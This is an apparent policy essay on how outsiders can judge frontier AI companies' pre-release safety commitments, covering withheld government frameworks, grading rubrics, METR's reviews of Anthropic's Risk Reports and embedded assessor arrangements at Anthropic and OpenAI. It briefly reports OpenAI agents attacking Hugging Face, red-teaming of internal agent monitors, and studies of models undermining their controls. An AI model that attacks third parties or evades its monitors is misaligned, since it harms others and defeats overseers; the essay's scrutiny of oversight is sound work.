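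"Licensing" fairly describes the effect in June, but not the legal form. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully require licences without a statute, and that the order did not cite one. Export control law gave the government another way to act, but it concerns foreign access. Anthropic's American customers lost the models only because the company chose to disable them for everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases but called this system arbitrary, because officials acted after the release and without clear rules.

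Both interventions also came before the voluntary framework was finished. They therefore say little about how it works.

#### A framework nobody outside can read

The administration reportedly completed the framework around the beginning of August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic facts that were still unknown, including which models the framework covers and who has access to it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and went to court to get it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group.

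*White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), by the small news site Bot Mutiny, reports on the government's letter of 30 October. Officials found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. One was a seven-page document, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government relied on exemptions for classified information, information that another law protects, and privileged communications within the government.

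The usual reasons for keeping test questions private apply to the NSA's tests, but they hardly justify withholding every line of a framework that companies are supposed to join voluntarily. The privilege for internal communications also seems unlikely to apply if officials shared the final text with developers, though a court would have to see the documents to decide.

The federal centre that tests frontier models has become less open too. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear politics could influence the centre's findings, while others hope closer contact with the president will bring it more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about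 an eighth of its British counterpart's.

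## How can outsiders judge such a commitment?

An outsider can grade the wording of a safety commitment or try to find out whether the company kept it. Grading the wording requires little more than a copy of the framework, but to check whether the company kept its commitment, outsiders need access to test results, internal records and unreleased models, which companies have only recently begun to provide.

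### Scoring the text

Researchers first graded the statements that companies published for the UK's 2023 summit by comparing each one with 42 practices the UK government had proposed. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites that review and proposes a method for grading the fuller frameworks that followed.

"A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks" proposes seven criteria in three groups. Effectiveness covers whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, and whether it allows for uncertainty. Adherence covers how hard the promises are to keep, how likely the company is to keep them, and whether the staff responsible have enough power. Assurance covers whether outsiders can understand the framework and whether third parties examine it. Graders mark each criterion from A to F, using 21 more specific indicators.

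Alaga and colleagues published only sample grades to show how their rubric works, so they ranked no real company. They also acknowledge that the rubric gives every criterion equal weight. If a framework earned an A on six criteria and an F on whether it would actually keep risk acceptable, it would still average better than a B (30 ÷ 7, or about 4.3, counting an A as 5 and an F as 0). A reader who looked only at the average would think well of a policy that fails to keep risk acceptable.

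METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve frameworks records only which of nine elements each one contains. All twelve had safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a process for updates, but only seven addressed elicitation.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, has graded the same twelve companies' frameworks much more strictly. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) uses 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where failures can kill people. No framework scored above 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Most of the frameworks lacked a numerical limit on acceptable risk and a clear threshold for pausing development.

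In its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute grades companies rather than documents, and safety frameworks are one of six areas it grades. It also surveys the companies, and for the winter 2025 edition it asked about whistleblowing policies, among other things. For the previous edition, OpenAI said in a reply the institute published that outside testers had received both early versions of its o3 model and the final candidates for launch. Such answers give graders facts that no framework contains, but the graders have to trust the company for some of them.

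| Scoring | Criteria | Scorers | Results | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaga and colleagues, 2024 | Seven, graded A to F | None for real frameworks | Sample grades only | Many criteria depend on the grader's judgement |
| METR, December 2025 | Presence of nine elements | METR | Three elements in all 12 frameworks, elicitation in seven | A vague promise counts as much as a firm one |
| Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | 65 | SaferAI researchers | 8% to 35% | A company may do more, or less, than it writes |
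| Future of Life Institute, winter 2025 | 35 indicators in six areas | Eight outside experts | C+ for Anthropic and OpenAI, C for Google DeepMind | One grade mixes policies, conduct and survey answers |

The 2025 scores are less useful now that Anthropic and Microsoft have revised their frameworks and the institute has published its summer 2026 index. They are still good evidence of what the older versions lacked.

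### Checking what companies did

A company with an excellent framework may still ignore it. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed about keeping eight promises to the US government. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on the promise to protect model weights.

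Wang and colleagues could count only what companies made public, so a company that protected its weights but disclosed little would score badly. The 11 companies that scored zero may therefore have protected their weights.

A dispute over OpenAI's o1 model illustrates the same difficulty. Critics complained in 2025 that OpenAI had not run some safety tests on the final version. Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety systems, replied that the company had tested near-final versions and that the later changes were too small to need new tests, according to CNBC's *OpenAI will show how models do on hallucination tests and 'illicit advice'*. He conceded that OpenAI could have explained this better. He may well have been right, but an outsider would have needed to compare the two versions to check.

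#### METR's reviews

METR has published the most work of this kind. Its list of updates shows five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, or sections of them, between October 2025 and November 2026. METR staff also spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Both exercises found previously unknown weaknesses.

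METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company shared its most capable internal models and information about how it used and monitored them. METR timed the exercise independently of product launches, so it could cover models that might never reach the public. The weakness is that each company approved which of its non-public information appeared in the report.

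In March, METR reviewed the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed both the argument and the redactions. Outsiders who can't read the deleted passages can at least learn whether an independent reviewer thought Anthropic had good reason to delete them.

#### A dispute over a threshold

METR's most useful check concerned whether Anthropic had crossed one of its own thresholds. In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just under two, and that it thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one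 indicator in the private report.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is hard to call false when the estimate is 1.97, but it sounded much more reassuring than "roughly two" would have.

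A second METR study, covering the period up to October, makes the threshold look even closer. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports an estimate of 1.9 on Anthropic's own index of test results, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The measurement cannot establish whether the pace of progress had doubled, because that interval extends well to either side of two.

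METR researcher Ajeya Cotra nevertheless read the study and Anthropic's policy as showing that the company had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. This was her own interpretation, not a formal METR finding. Mowshowitz recounts it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI).

The public cannot easily decide who is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would help other companies go faster too, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown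 Calls* (2026).

His reason is serious, since METR was studying the danger that AI development goes too fast. But because of the redactions, readers have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement, because METR has much less to gain from a reassuring answer and was free to disagree with the company.

#### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI gave outside investigators far less time after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit initially had two days at OpenAI, later extended to six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents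 often missed key details or were wrong and overconfident.

Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, so the magazine is not a neutral observer. Still, the investigators themselves acknowledged the limits of their work. Their report could establish some of what happened, but six days was too short to rule out other failures.

### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have since let assessors work inside their companies for longer. Both also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary promises that includes outside assessment. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access".

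#### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture.

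Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published, so the final terms look like a real concession by Anthropic.

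Withholding the architecture is a bigger problem than withholding customer data, since the architecture may affect how well anyone can monitor a model. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details when a question depends on them. METR also keeps the team's work from its other staff, including those who work with Anthropic on separate projects.

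The fear of leaks has some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. The company is setting up three tiers of access:

- In the lowest, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish.
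- In the middle tier, they see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.
- METR's tier adds employee-like access.

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report. It is in the lowest tier, so Anthropic could stop it from publishing its review. A published review from SecureBio is therefore weaker evidence than one from METR.

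Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic, because banks have rotating teams of examiners and processes that have been examined for decades. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell is right that six people cannot cover a whole lab. Bank examiners also answer to a government, whereas Anthropic chose METR. But with access to internal records, the team can find things that a much larger group of outsiders would miss.

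#### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced narrower arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, the company had already published principles for assessors in September, which give it time to fix problems before findings are published. This delay makes sense when a report describes a weakness that attackers could use, but less so when the finding is only embarrassing.

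| Assessor | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or controls, and whether anyone could tell | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model and monitoring records from that run | Findings, subject to redaction |
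| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests and past records | One report, subject to redaction, with no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Mowshowitz lists these terms.

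This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company influence over the evidence most likely to reveal a skipped review. McCauley learned of the India test from an employee's remark. Under Apollo's terms, such a remark would be only a lead until OpenAI confirmed it or Apollo found a record.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses the pilot's limits. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will report what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI provides the computing and office space. The unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee, and Transluce can also take disputes there. The public will get nothing about internal-only models, even though one of them was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

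Goodfire's role looks least like an audit. The main readers of its findings will be OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models. Mowshowitz calls this close to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. This shows that Goodfire has some independence, but also how close the two companies are.

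#### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI approves in advance whom Apollo's team may interview. The team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it.

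An employee who thinks the company broke its own rules is unlikely to speak to outsiders if the company has to be told first. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would avoid this problem.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also accused it of retreating from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the outside Hugging Face investigators, wrote that OpenAI now treated the pledge as "an awkward overpromise". The researchers have a personal stake because they were fired in a dispute over sharing information with outsiders, but the published terms support their complaint.

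OpenAI replied that no standard exists yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying assessors receive some of the same internal resources as its researchers, including source code and training data.

That is a fair description of useful access, and it is more than outside testers used to get. In an earlier account, OpenAI said it gave independent teams early versions of models to evaluate before release, starting with GPT-4. But "some of the same resources" is well short of "employee-like", and Anthropic, a competitor, was willing to go further in its terms with METR.

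### Outside compliance reviews

A more important objection, from Mowshowitz, is that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Apollo may find out whether a model tried to escape its controls, and Transluce may find out whether the alignment tests are any good, but neither has been asked to look for a model that should have had a review and didn't.

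In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Homewood and colleagues propose that an independent reviewer compare what a company did with what its framework required. Reviews could range from minimal to comprehensive, depending on who does them, what the reviewers may see and how much they publish. Homewood and colleagues accept that reviews would cost money and create security risks, and could damage a company's reputation. Alaga and colleagues likewise suggest audits by a third party with access to confidential information and key staff.

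Anthropic's October 2024 policy promised an outside review of its procedures about once a year. This work is easier than METR's because the reviewer doesn't have to decide whether a model is dangerous. A similar reviewer for the joint board could have asked for a list of every product and trial that used an OpenAI model, with the date each began, and a list of the board's approvals. Comparing the two would have shown that the India test started without the board's approval, which outsiders instead learned after a former employee talked to a reporter.

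The method would work less well for GPT-4 Turbo, because Murati sent the model to the board, so the lists would match. Only the messages between her, Altman and Kwon would show that someone had tried to avoid the review. A compliance reviewer therefore also needs some internal correspondence, which is why the lack of Slack access matters.

### When the commitment changes

A company can avoid breaking a commitment in its framework by revising the framework first. Revisions are often necessary, since tests become outdated and developers learn which safeguards work. They are harder to judge when a company relaxes a commitment just as it becomes difficult to keep.

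#### Anthropic's promise to define the next level

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to define its AI Safety Level 4 by the time it reached Level 3. When it released Claude Opus 4 under the Level 3 standard in May 2025, its policy did not contain the full definition of Level 4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported the discrepancy on the day of the release.

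Anthropic answered that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It added that the current policy did give capability thresholds for the next level. Obsolete replied that the original promise had included detailed tests for early warning signs, which were still missing. The main list of changes on Anthropic's website omitted the promise's removal, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page showed it.

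Anthropic had changed the rule months before Opus 4, so this was not a last-minute rewrite to allow the release. The criticism about notice is stronger, because few readers compare marked-up copies of a long policy, and a company that drops a promise can easily say so in the summary.

#### OpenAI's clause about competitors

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, lets the company relax its safeguards after a competitor's risky release. The argument for this clause is that attackers will use the least protected model available, so strict limits on OpenAI's model may inconvenience honest customers while preventing little harm.

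Critics worry that the clause lets the least careful company set the standard for the others. OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the competitor, but it could still weaken its safeguards a lot. If its safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests and a competitor's block 60%, OpenAI could drop to 61% and still be more protective. A third company with a similar clause could then lower its own safeguards to match the new norm.

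OpenAI's other condition, that the change must not meaningfully increase overall risk, should prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met. A second dangerous model can add risk even when one already exists, for example by being cheaper or easier to use. The requirement to publicly acknowledge any adjustment is more useful to outsiders, because they can then dispute the reasoning.

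#### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Under its earlier policies, it would pause training if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and much of the old promise to pause is now among the recommendations.

The company argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It also found that the science of testing was too immature to show clearly whether a model had crossed some thresholds. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told TIME that he understood the change but feared that danger might now grow gradually, without a single moment that set off an alarm.

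In return, Anthropic promised regular Risk Reports, which have already benefited outsiders. METR could question the August report's claim about research speed because Anthropic had written the claim down and let METR see the evidence. But the rewrite also weakened the promise that outsiders can hold Anthropic to. When METR found it plausible that the company had crossed its early warning threshold, no rule required Anthropic to stop.

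### A seven-question test

These cases suggest seven questions for any commitment to review models before release:

1. Is the threshold public?
2. Can a test settle whether a model has reached it?
3. Does the commitment cover every release, including limited trials and partners' products?
4. Can the reviewer stop a release?
5. Does the company publish the result?
6. Can an outsider check it?
7. What follows a breach?

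Adding up the answers would be a mistake, because a good answer to one question may not make up for a bad answer to another. If the threshold is secret, for example, outsiders cannot tell which releases the commitment covers, however broad its wording.

The table applies the test to the joint board as Microsoft and OpenAI described it in 2023, and to Microsoft's framework of February 2026. The framework is a good comparison because it shows what Microsoft, one of the board's two founders, now promises on its own.

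| Question | Joint board, 2023 | Microsoft's framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public threshold? | No | Yes, in written levels for each kind of risk |
| Settled by a test? | Unknown, since the companies named no test | Partly; task length is measurable, "meaningful uplift" much less so |
| Every release? | Partly; first releases and downstream deployments, but only above the secret threshold | Partly; Microsoft's own frontier models, but not models it only hosts |
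| Power to stop? | Apparently, since OpenAI wrote that the board approves deployments | No separate reviewer; executives decide, and must pause if they cannot reduce a high risk |
| Published result? | No | Partly; summaries for companies that build on its models |
| Outside check? | No; third parties might test a model, but nobody outside checked the board | Only if Microsoft's own experts call in outside evaluators |
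| After a breach? | Nothing stated | Internal audit and a channel for staff to report concerns, plus a possible fine where California's law applies |

Microsoft's framework is clearly better on the threshold, but the 2023 statement is better in two other ways, at least as written. It covered downstream deployment, and it required a board that included a second company to approve releases above the threshold.

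OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee shows that a separate reviewer can affect when a model is released. At the trial in 2026, its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and met no resistance. On other occasions, its requests for more data had delayed a model in practice. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that wants OpenAI's nonprofit to keep control of the company, welcomed this but pointed out that the public still does not know when or why the committee stepped in.

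Microsoft could publish a short report on every model that reaches the deeper assessment, and let an outside reviewer compare those reports with a full list of launches. This would improve its answers on publication and outside checks without giving up control of its releases. Anthropic's agreement with METR shows that a company can let outsiders publish unwelcome findings and still protect its secrets, though the redactions in November show how much a company may choose to withhold.

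The seventh question, what happens if a company breaks its promise, is the easiest to overlook because companies rarely answer it in advance. Simple consequences would be suspending the release until the review is finished, telling the board of directors, and publicly disclosing the lapse by a fixed date. None of these is known to have followed Microsoft's India test.
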